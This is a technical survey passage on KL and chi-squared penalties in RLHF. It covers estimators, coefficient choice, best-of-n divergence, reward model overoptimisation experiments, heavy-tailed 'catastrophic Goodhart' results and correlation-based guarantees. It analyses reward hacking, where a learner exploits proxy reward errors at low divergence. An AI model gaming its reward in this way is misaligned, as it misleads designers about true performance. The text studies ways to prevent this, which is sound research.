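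The log ratio of a single response is a noisy estimate of the KL, and it can be negative even though the KL cannot. Many recent recipes use a steadier estimate due to John Schulman, which for each token is

ρ/π − 1 − ln(ρ/π).

This estimate is never negative, and its average is the KL because ρ/π averages 1 over the learner's tokens. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) uses a low-variance estimate of this type with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so it needs no value network. The KL term goes directly into the loss and leaves the rewards unchanged.

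With that placement, Schulman's estimate, like FAIRL's reward, has the right average but a different gradient. Differentiating it with the sampled tokens held fixed gives, on average in each state, the gradient of forward KL. The pull on a token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, is then π − ρ. In the earlier example, the learner chooses an action half the time although it makes up only 1% of the data. The pull on that action is 0.49, and it rises only to 0.499 if the action is ten times rarer in the data. Under the true gradient of reverse KL, it would rise from 1.15 to 1.73. Two recipes with the same λ can therefore resist rare behaviour quite differently.

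### Choosing the coefficient

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty to keep responses varied and to keep the learner in the range where the reward model is valid. In their tasks of continuing a text in a given style, labellers rated only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

They found that runs with the same λ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference policy. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target KL and adjusted λ after each step:

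new λ = λ × (1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

If the KL is too high, λ rises by at most 2% a step, so it takes about 35 steps to double.

Most recipes keep λ constant. For InstructGPT, both 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The helpful and harmless assistant was trained with 0.001. These values are hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, because the best policy depends only on r/λ. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference policy's responses had mean 0 and variance 1.

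On that scale, a coefficient of 0.001 is very weak. A gain of one standard deviation in the score would offset the penalty for a KL of up to 1,000 nats, or almost 4 nats for every token of a 256-token response. Training normally ends long before the penalty could balance the reward, so the number of steps and the learning rate affect how far the learner moves more than λ does.

The reference policy can also change between rounds of training. In *Safe RLHF*, the first round of reinforcement learning used the fine-tuned model as its reference, and the second used the result of the first. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round, but the distance from the original demonstrations can keep growing.

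### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The best policy under this objective is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/λ), as in offline reinforcement learning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the evidence that a response is good, and their normalised product is the posterior. Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the learner to that posterior, so training fits the learner to a fixed target distribution.

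Under this interpretation, the penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. A story-writing model would write the same story every time it received the same prompt, which is a poor result even if the story is excellent. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse.

It also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. To stop a model from swearing, a designer could set the probability of every response that contains a swear word to zero and keep the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If the reference policy swears in 1% of its responses, the KL divergence of this target from the reference policy is only 0.01 nats.

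But the reward model supplies the evidence for this posterior, so its errors shift the posterior just as its correct judgements do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training reaches the posterior only at convergence. With a very weak penalty, training may stop far short of it.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the result for an agent's whole trajectories. The proof lets the learner choose any distribution over trajectories, which is unrealistic when the environment's responses are partly random. Suppose a web search fails half the time for reasons outside the agent's control. Successful searches are more common under the posterior, but the agent cannot make them more common by choosing different tokens.

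Korbak and colleagues say that their account does not yet explain why, in earlier experiments, average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. A simple case gives part of the answer. Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Reweighting by exp(r/λ) moves the curve up by σ²/λ without changing its shape, and the KL is σ²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

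gain in score = σ√(2 KL).

Raising the proxy reward by two standard deviations requires a KL divergence of 2 nats, and raising it by four requires 8. The true reward can behave differently.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection works on whole responses as it does on single actions, with the reward model's score in place of the estimated value. To find its KL from the reference policy, let u be the probability that a fresh response would score lower than the chosen one. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the density ratio between the two policies. The KL is therefore the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u over chosen responses. The average of ln u is −1/n, so

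KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, and at n = 1,000 it is still only 5.9.

Many papers treated the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two responses tie, which fails when the same response can be sampled twice. If a model has two equally likely answers, for example, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. With n = 16 and no response more likely than 1 in 100,000, the formula is within 0.005 nats of the true value. It therefore works well for long responses, each of which is usually very improbable.

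Best-of-n also limits the density ratio. A response can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, so it can become at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. With n = 16, a one-in-a-million response has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of being selected. A policy trained to the same KL of 1.84 nats could produce that response about 17% of the time.

### Measuring overoptimisation

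In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as the proxy score rises. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or by PPO, and tracked the gold score.

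The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

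One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer scored highest under a 12-million-parameter proxy as n grew.

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

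Results for single questions are less regular than the averages. The last row also shows a weakness in the design, because the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL but did not change the gold score at any given KL, so the effect was much like stopping training early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

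The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, most of which were left at their defaults. PPO also limits how fast the policy changes, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained. KL was also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

*SuperHF* (2023) reports a larger effect. Its RLHF runs ended with an average test reward of −2.86 with no penalty, −1.85 at a coefficient of 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. The paper attributes the poor results at low coefficients to unstable training. These results don't contradict Gao and colleagues, because they compare scores at the end of training rather than at equal KL. A penalty can improve the final score of a run that goes on too long, even if it is no better than stopping the run earlier.

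*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores but could not describe the relationship neatly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K. This rule closely fitted their data from experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten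 times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. Their theory assumes that each response's quality is independent of every other's, whereas real reward models can learn from similar responses. The experiments used best-of-n and direct reweighting, so they don't show how much KL a PPO run would need for the same gain.

### Who still uses the penalty

In recipes from 2025 and 2026, the use of the KL penalty depends mainly on the type of reward. With a learned reward model, the penalty remains common but is often weak. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), for instance, ran PPO with a fixed coefficient of 0.001.

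Use of the KL penalty has changed more for verifiable rewards, where a program checks a final answer or runs the model's code. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the trend to the fact that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, citing Gao and colleagues for the second point. They also warn that dropping it is risky when the reward comes from a learned model or from a language model acting as a judge.

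*LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) give the GRPO objective without a reference policy. Both keep PPO's clipping, which compares the learner only with the policy that generated the latest batch. Even if clipping limited each update to a relative increase of 20%, a token's probability could rise from 1% to 38% in 20 updates.

The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when the checker is right about every response, because the reward then stays reliable even on unfamiliar responses. Real checkers are less complete. For example, Ackermann and colleagues describe rewards that give points for correct formatting as well as for a correct answer, so a learner can focus on the formatting.

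A weak KL penalty may not hold back the best achievable policy. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 5% of the time. A learner that always solves it, and keeps the reference policy's proportions among correct responses, has a KL divergence from the reference policy of ln 20, or about 3 nats. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.003. If the penalty slows learning, this is more likely because actual training changes the policy much more than necessary, including many tokens that have no bearing on correctness.

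Other methods for training with verifiable rewards keep the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* trains a model to write programs that solve physical equations, and applies the penalty at each token relative to the fine-tuned model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) includes it to prevent severe departures from the reference. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) aims to remove particular knowledge from a model and uses the penalty to limit other changes.

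*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives stability as its reason for the KL penalty. When the reward came only at the end of an episode, GRPO without a KL term got worse as training went on. The KL term in that comparison penalized departure from the policy that had just produced the training batch, so the result supports limiting the size of each update but provides little evidence about whether staying near a fixed body of data helps.

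Some researchers have replaced the KL penalty even for learned reward models. Ackermann and colleagues penalise steep gradients in the learner's objective, on the theory that exploits tend to be sharp peaks where a small change in the response loses the reward. Models trained this way won more comparisons judged by GPT than models trained with a KL penalty. The theory doesn't cover broad regions where the reward model is consistently wrong.

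In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object that keeping a policy near its reference also suppresses useful improvement. Their method adjusts the reward to allow for errors in the reward model and uses KL only to help decide how large an error to allow for. Its gold score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. To stop at such a peak in practice, a designer would need a measure of true reward that the learner had not been trained on.

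## What a divergence limit guarantees about the true reward

A designer who cannot measure the true reward can still measure the proxy reward and the learner's divergence from the reference policy. What the designer can infer about the true reward from these two numbers depends on the proxy's errors.

Write the proxy as the true reward plus an error X. Let ν be the reference policy's distribution, μ the learner's, and w = μ/ν the density ratio. Then

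gain in true reward = gain in proxy − (average X under μ − average X under ν).

The designer can measure the gain in proxy reward, but the bracketed term, the shift in error, is unknown and needs an upper bound. The same algebra works whether the distribution is over visited state-action pairs or over a language model's responses to a prompt.

### Three bounds on the shift in error

The shift is the sum of (μ − ν)X. If X never exceeds B in size, the shift is at most B times the sum of |μ − ν|, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(2 KL), where KL is the reverse KL from learner to reference. So

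shift ≤ B √(2 KL).

A weaker assumption is that extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve. Formally, X is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, under ν, the average of exp(k(X − mean)) is at most exp(k²σ²/2) for every number k. The derivation of the best policy under a KL penalty showed that no policy's average Q minus λ KL can exceed λ ln Z. Putting the centred error in place of Q gives

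shift − λ KL ≤ λ ln[average under ν of exp((X − mean)/λ)] ≤ σ²/(2λ).

This holds for every positive λ, and λ = σ/√(2 KL) gives the tightest result:

shift ≤ σ √(2 KL).

Errors between −B and B are sub-Gaussian with a scale of at most B, so this bound implies the first one. If the errors are exactly Gaussian, a learner that reweights by exp(X/λ) meets the bound with equality.

The third bound assumes only that the error has a finite variance. The shift equals the average over ν of (w − 1)(X − mean). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (w − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence, so

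shift ≤ √(variance of X × chi-squared).

In the earlier three-action example, where the proxy overrated the rare action by 10 points, the average error shifted by 4.9. The variance of the error is 0.99 and the chi-squared divergence is 24.25, so the third bound is also 4.90. The first bound is about 9.0 if B is half the range of the errors, which is allowed because adding a constant to X doesn't change the shift in its average.

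A limit on action probabilities guarantees much less. The earlier limit of 0.01 nats on the average action KL ensured only that the visitation KL was at most 1 nat, so the error could shift by up to 1.41B out of a possible 2B.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Finite variance in the errors is not enough to give a bound in terms of KL. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a strong version of this for heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

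Suppose X exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for every t above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance 0.75. Now let the learner raise the probability of exceeding some large t to 10/t, scaling everything above t up evenly and everything below t down evenly. With p = t⁻³ and q = 10/t, the cost is

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

| t | Learner's chance of exceeding t | Rise in average error | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
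|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

As t grows, the learner exploits the error less often but gains more each time, so the average stays at about 15. The KL shrinks because it multiplies the logarithm of the density ratio by a probability that falls much faster than the logarithm rises. Larger average gains also require very little KL. At t = 1 billion, raising the probability to 1,000/t increases the average error by 1,500 with a KL of about 0.00005 nats.

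Chi-squared divergence moves in the opposite direction. The third bound implies that any learner that raises this average error by 15 must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 15²/0.75 = 300.

With lighter tails, the same change requires a much larger divergence. If X followed a standard normal distribution, raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 to 1% would require about 5,000 nats, and the 1,000,000 row would require about 5 million. For an exponential distribution, where X exceeds t with probability exp(−t), the required divergence settles near 10 nats, which is why the exponential marks the boundary.

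Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models whose score depends only on the finished response. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive KL limit, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. They construct this policy by multiplying the probabilities of all responses with the same score by the same factor, so the KL divergence between the two policies' response distributions is no larger than the divergence between their score distributions.

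The true reward hardly changes if its own tails are light. If it is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, the second bound implies that a KL of 0.0003 can change it by at most 0.024σ, while the proxy rises by 15. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, although the learner ends up about as good as the reference policy. A real catastrophe would require a true reward with a heavy lower tail, such as one with rare, enormous disasters that the proxy does not measure, and a KL limit would not rule those out either.

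The formal result doesn't apply to a bounded proxy, but the bound may be too large to help. With a bound of B = 1,000, a KL of 0.0003 still allows a shift of 24. Clipping extreme scores can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would lose its incentive to pursue very large gains and avoid very large losses.

### Light tails and independence

When the proxy's error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, optimising the proxy does increase the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the best policy's true reward then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

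The learner reweights responses by exp(proxy/λ), which equals exp(true reward/λ) × exp(X/λ). If the true reward and X are independent under the reference policy, the second factor does not change the distribution of true reward. The learner therefore gets the same true reward as if it had optimised the true reward directly at the same λ, but with a larger KL divergence from the reference policy.

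For example, let the true reward and the error be independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation 1. At a KL of 2 nats, the proxy rises by 2.83 and the true reward by half as much, 1.41. The second bound guarantees a rise of only 2.83 − 2 = 0.83 in the true reward, because it also covers errors that depend on the true reward.

A proxy can have light tails and no bias at any level of true reward and still be useless at extreme scores if its error is not independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider a true reward that follows a standard normal distribution and an error that averages zero at every level of true reward. The error has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Nearly all responses whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold are then mediocre ones with large errors, and their average true reward tends to 0 as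 the threshold rises.

To see which case real reward models resemble, Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. The small model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly like a bell curve, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and raise the average score by only about 0.026. This is far from the exploitation at low KL divergence shown in the table, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

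Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but do not prove them, because heavy tails in the error and the true reward could cancel. The theorem also does not imply that training will find the low-KL exploits. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL are more likely to both grow large. But they expect little gain in true reward if the designer caps the KL and the errors are heavy-tailed, because the learner can make an exploit more severe without increasing the KL.

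Their tests do not explain the drop in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured, since light tails and independence together should have prevented it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails because responses that exploit a reward model's errors may also have features that people dislike.

### Correlated proxies

A designer rarely knows the tails of the proxy's error but may have evidence that the proxy is reasonable in ordinary use. Laidlaw and colleagues base their guarantee on such evidence. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is a positive number r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The definition allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount elsewhere.

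Let P and R be the proxy and the true reward, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The average of P × R is then r. Let g be the learner's average P, its proxy gain in standard deviations. Treat P − rR as the error. Its variance is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r², so the third bound gives

g − r × (learner's average R) ≤ √((1 − r²) × chi-squared).

Rearranging gives Laidlaw and colleagues' bound:

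gain in true reward ≥ [g − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)] / r.

Liu and colleagues instead calculate the exact worst case over every true reward with the given correlation, and train the policy to maximise it. They use Lagrange multipliers, but the result also follows from splitting R into two parts:

R = rP + √(1 − r²) Y,

where Y has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The learner's average Y is the covariance of w and Y under the reference policy. The variance of w is chi-squared, and P accounts for g² of it. In the worst case, Y is perfectly negatively correlated with what remains, so

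worst-case gain = rg − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − g²).

The two bounds cross zero at the same point. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is positive when g² > (1 − r²) × chi-squared. The exact worst case is positive when r²g² > (1 − r²)(chi-squared − g²), and moving the g² terms to one side gives the same condition. Here are both for r = 0.6 and a chi-squared of 1:

| Proxy gain g | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Exact worst case |
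|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.33 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Both therefore guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies. They differ in how large a gain or loss they allow for, so training on them can still produce different policies.

Dividing g by the square root of chi-squared gives the correlation between the density ratio and the proxy under the reference policy. Call it c. The condition for a certified improvement becomes

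c² + r² > 1.

With r = 0.6, the guarantee requires the density ratio to have a correlation c above 0.8 with the proxy. If the ratio increases linearly with the proxy, c is 1 and any positive r is enough. But a density ratio can't be negative, so the relationship can't stay linear when the learner moves far from the reference policy.

How soon this becomes a problem depends on the penalty. A KL penalty makes the density ratio exponential in the score, while a chi-squared penalty makes it linear in the score, with negative values set to zero. The next table gives the correlation r needed to certify an improvement under each penalty, for a single prompt whose proxy scores follow a bell curve.

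| Proxy gain (standard deviations) | KL of the KL-penalised policy | r needed, KL penalty | r needed, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

A chi-squared penalty achieves a given proxy gain with the smallest possible chi-squared divergence, so no other penalty can work with a lower r. Even with this penalty, a gain of two standard deviations requires a very good proxy.

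A policy that fails this test may still have improved. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy raises both the proxy and the true reward but no policy passes the test. In these problems, much of the proxy's variation comes from states where the learner has no choice to make, so the learner's density ratio cannot vary with the proxy there. They also show that for every r there are problems in which maximising the bound leads to the best policy.

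### What the correlation bounds require

Both bounds need a value for r, which depends on the unknown true reward. Designers could estimate it by having people evaluate a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues instead tried several values for each task and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for glucose monitoring, but they aren't measurements of the real correlation. If designers overestimate r, they can certify a policy that makes things worse. Underestimating it is safe because a policy that passes at one value of r also passes at any higher value.

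The learner must also never do anything that the reference policy never does, because the correlation does not cover such behaviour. In theory, a chi-squared limit rules this out because the divergence becomes infinite. In practice, a discriminator estimates the density ratio, and Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still visited states that the reference policy never visits, because the discriminator had too little training. Their own bound on the estimation error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

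The divergence must also be measured between visitation distributions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. KL divergence gives no such guarantee even between visitation distributions, because Kwa and colleagues' argument applies there as well.

Considering every correlated reward can also make the learner too cautious, since many of those rewards are implausible. Liu and colleagues offer a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This limits the rewards considered in the worst case and shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to, but its advantage shrinks if the true reward depends on features not on the list.

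### Coverage and chi-squared preference optimisation

The third bound is especially useful for learned reward models, because the average squared error on the reference policy's responses is something training can reduce. If a learner pays a penalty of λ × chi-squared, then however far it moves,

shift − λ × chi-squared ≤ √(variance × chi-squared) − λ × chi-squared ≤ variance/(4λ).

The penalty grows in proportion to chi-squared, while the possible error grows only with the square root of chi-squared, so the penalty eventually exceeds the error. The corresponding limit for KL, σ²/(2λ), has the same form, but σ depends on the worst rare errors, which barely affect the variance.

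Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 10. The variance of the error is only 0.0001. At λ = 0.1, a KL-penalised learner gives that response almost every time, because the factor exp(10/0.1) = exp(100) far outweighs its one-in-a-million starting probability. A learner with a chi-squared penalty of the same strength gives it about once in 20,000 responses.

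*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training method. It starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on people's comparisons. Taking the logarithm of the reweighting formula shows that λ ln w equals the reward plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, so DPO can use λ ln w in place of the reward when predicting which response people prefer. The new method replaces ln w with w + ln w, which corresponds to a penalty of half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. The KL term is included mainly to keep every ratio positive. If rewards range from 0 to M, the largest density ratio under the best policy grows roughly as M/λ, compared with exp(M/λ) for KL alone.

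Their guarantee uses a coverage coefficient C, a policy's average density ratio, which equals 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. With n comparisons, N candidate policies and a well-chosen λ, the learner's true reward falls short of any chosen policy's by at most an amount of order

√(C ln N / n),

where C belongs to the chosen policy. The learner can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well. For DPO, the corresponding result depends on the worst coverage among all the candidates, including policies that nobody would want.

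One of Huang and colleagues' examples has four actions. A safe action has a true reward of 0.5 and makes up half the data. Two rare actions each have probability 1/(2n), one with a true reward of 1 and the other with 0. The fourth action also has a true reward of 0. The comparisons often include neither rare action, and the learner may then guess wrongly which one is good. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, the KL-penalised learner takes the bad rare action almost every time. A learner with their penalty takes it about 0.24% of the time and otherwise takes the safe action.

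A stronger KL penalty fixes this example. At λ = 1/ln n, about 0.11, the KL-penalised learner takes the safe action 98% of the time. Huang and colleagues need a more complex construction to rule out every strength of KL penalty.

Their guarantee also requires that the comparisons be between responses sampled from the reference policy and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response depend exponentially on the difference in reward. The hidden constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Choosing the best λ requires knowing C for the policy the designer wants to match, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose λ from data.

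### When KL is enough

Later work finds that KL can be enough if the learner also allows for uncertainty in its reward estimates. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract from each estimated reward an allowance that is larger where the data are sparse. This method, known as pessimism, makes the learner less likely to choose untested responses even before the KL penalty is applied.

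They measure success by true reward minus the KL penalty. Their method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε to get within ε of the best achievable value, compared with the usual 1/ε² for true reward alone. The data must cover the best penalised policy, and they prove that no method can achieve this rate without that coverage. They need neither pessimism nor coverage for divergences whose function f has curvature above a fixed positive amount everywhere, such as chi-squared. KL doesn't meet this condition, because the curvature of its f, w ln w, shrinks towards zero as the density ratio w grows.

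A learner that nearly maximises true reward minus a KL penalty cannot do much worse than the reference policy. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so its penalised value equals its true reward, and the best penalised value is at least as high. If the learner's penalised value is within ε of the best, its true reward is therefore at most ε below the reference policy's. It may still be well below that of the best policy the data cover, because the penalty discourages the learner from moving far from the reference policy.

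*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards are bounded, a learner can use the estimated rewards as they are, without pessimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy's density ratios relative to the reference policy lie between exp(−1/λ) and exp(1/λ), so the reference policy's data always cover that policy to some extent. But the error bound then includes a factor of exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1, so the guarantee is of little use when the penalty is weak.

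Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) study a finite table of S prompts and A responses in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. C is now the largest density ratio of the best penalised policy. The pessimistic method's gap is of order SAC/(λn) when the penalty is strong and √(SAC/n) when it is weak, with the change at a λ of about √(SAC/n). They prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) extends this line of work to problems with many steps, where coverage is defined by comparing the visitation distributions of the best penalised policy and the behaviour policy.

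These coverage results all assume that more data would remove the proxy's error. They don't help when the proxy is average speed on the highway, because the simulator measures speed perfectly and pessimism has no uncertainty to subtract. The correlation bounds still apply in that case, given a value for r.

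## Action-level and visitation-level penalties compared

Suppose a learner risks falling, at every step, into a bad state that it can never leave. The chance of falling in is 0.001 per step under the reference policy and 0.01 under the learner's. While the learner is still outside, the KL divergence between the two policies' choices is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats,

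so an action-level penalty would be very small. After 100 steps, though, the learner is in the bad state with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, compared with 10% for the reference policy.

The action-level penalty is small because it applies only while the learner has a choice. On the step when the learner enters the bad state, the log ratio is ln 10, about 2.3. The two policies behave identically inside the bad state, so later steps there add no penalty. A visitation-level penalty applies for as long as the learner stays there. With γ at 0.99, the learner spends 50% of its discounted time in the bad state, and the reference policy spends 9%. The density ratio is 5.5, so under a KL penalty on states each step there adds a penalty of λ ln 5.5, or 1.7λ.

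The learner has a choice only half the time, so the action KL averages just 0.007 nats over the whole visitation distribution. The visitation KL is 0.56 nats, about 79 times as large. A designer could compensate by multiplying λ by 79, but this would also multiply the penalty on harmless changes by 79. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) points out that two policies can choose different actions and still visit every state equally often, for example where actions have no effect on later states. A visitation penalty on such a change includes only the difference in actions, while changes with lasting consequences receive an additional penalty.

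### How the gap grows with the horizon

The comparison of trajectories showed that the visitation KL is at most the average action KL divided by 1 − γ. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) proves the same bound from the flow constraints. Let K be the visitation KL over states and actions, Kₛ the KL over states alone, and A the average action KL on the learner's states.

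1. By the chain rule, K = Kₛ + A.
2. A policy's state visits are a mixture of starts, with weight 1 − γ, and arrivals from earlier states, with weight γ. The KL between two such mixtures is at most the weighted average of the KLs between their parts. Both policies start in the same way, so Kₛ is at most γ times the KL between their arrivals.
3. The environment turns visited states and actions into arrivals by the same random process for both policies. Applying the same process to two distributions can't increase the KL between them, so the KL between arrivals is at most K.

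Together these give K ≤ γK + A, and therefore

K ≤ A/(1 − γ).

The factor is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. In the example, the bound is 0.71 nats and the actual value is 0.56 nats.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal if the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text generation is one of the few environments that meet this condition, because the state is the text so far. For a language model answering a prompt, the two KL penalties therefore differ only by a constant factor, which changing λ can offset.

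The proof that action-level penalties cannot guarantee an improvement also relies on a long horizon. In its construction, the reference policy leaves a good state for a permanent bad one with probability 1 − γ at each step. The proxy ranks these two states in the wrong order. It still correlates with the true reward overall because it is accurate on two other states, where the learner's choices make no difference.

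If the learner doubles its chance of leaving the good state, the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to about two thirds, almost regardless of γ. The action KL in the good state is only about 0.39 × (1 − γ), which shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. For any penalty strength fixed in advance, a long enough horizon makes the penalty smaller than the gain in proxy reward. In a particular environment, a stronger penalty could still prevent the exploit, but it would also block other changes.

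### Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), is unrelated to the preference-tuning method with the same acronym. It maximises the proxy return minus λ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence between visitation distributions, a form that comes from their lower bound on true reward. Training repeats five steps:

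1. Run the learner and the reference policy to collect the same number of trajectories from each.
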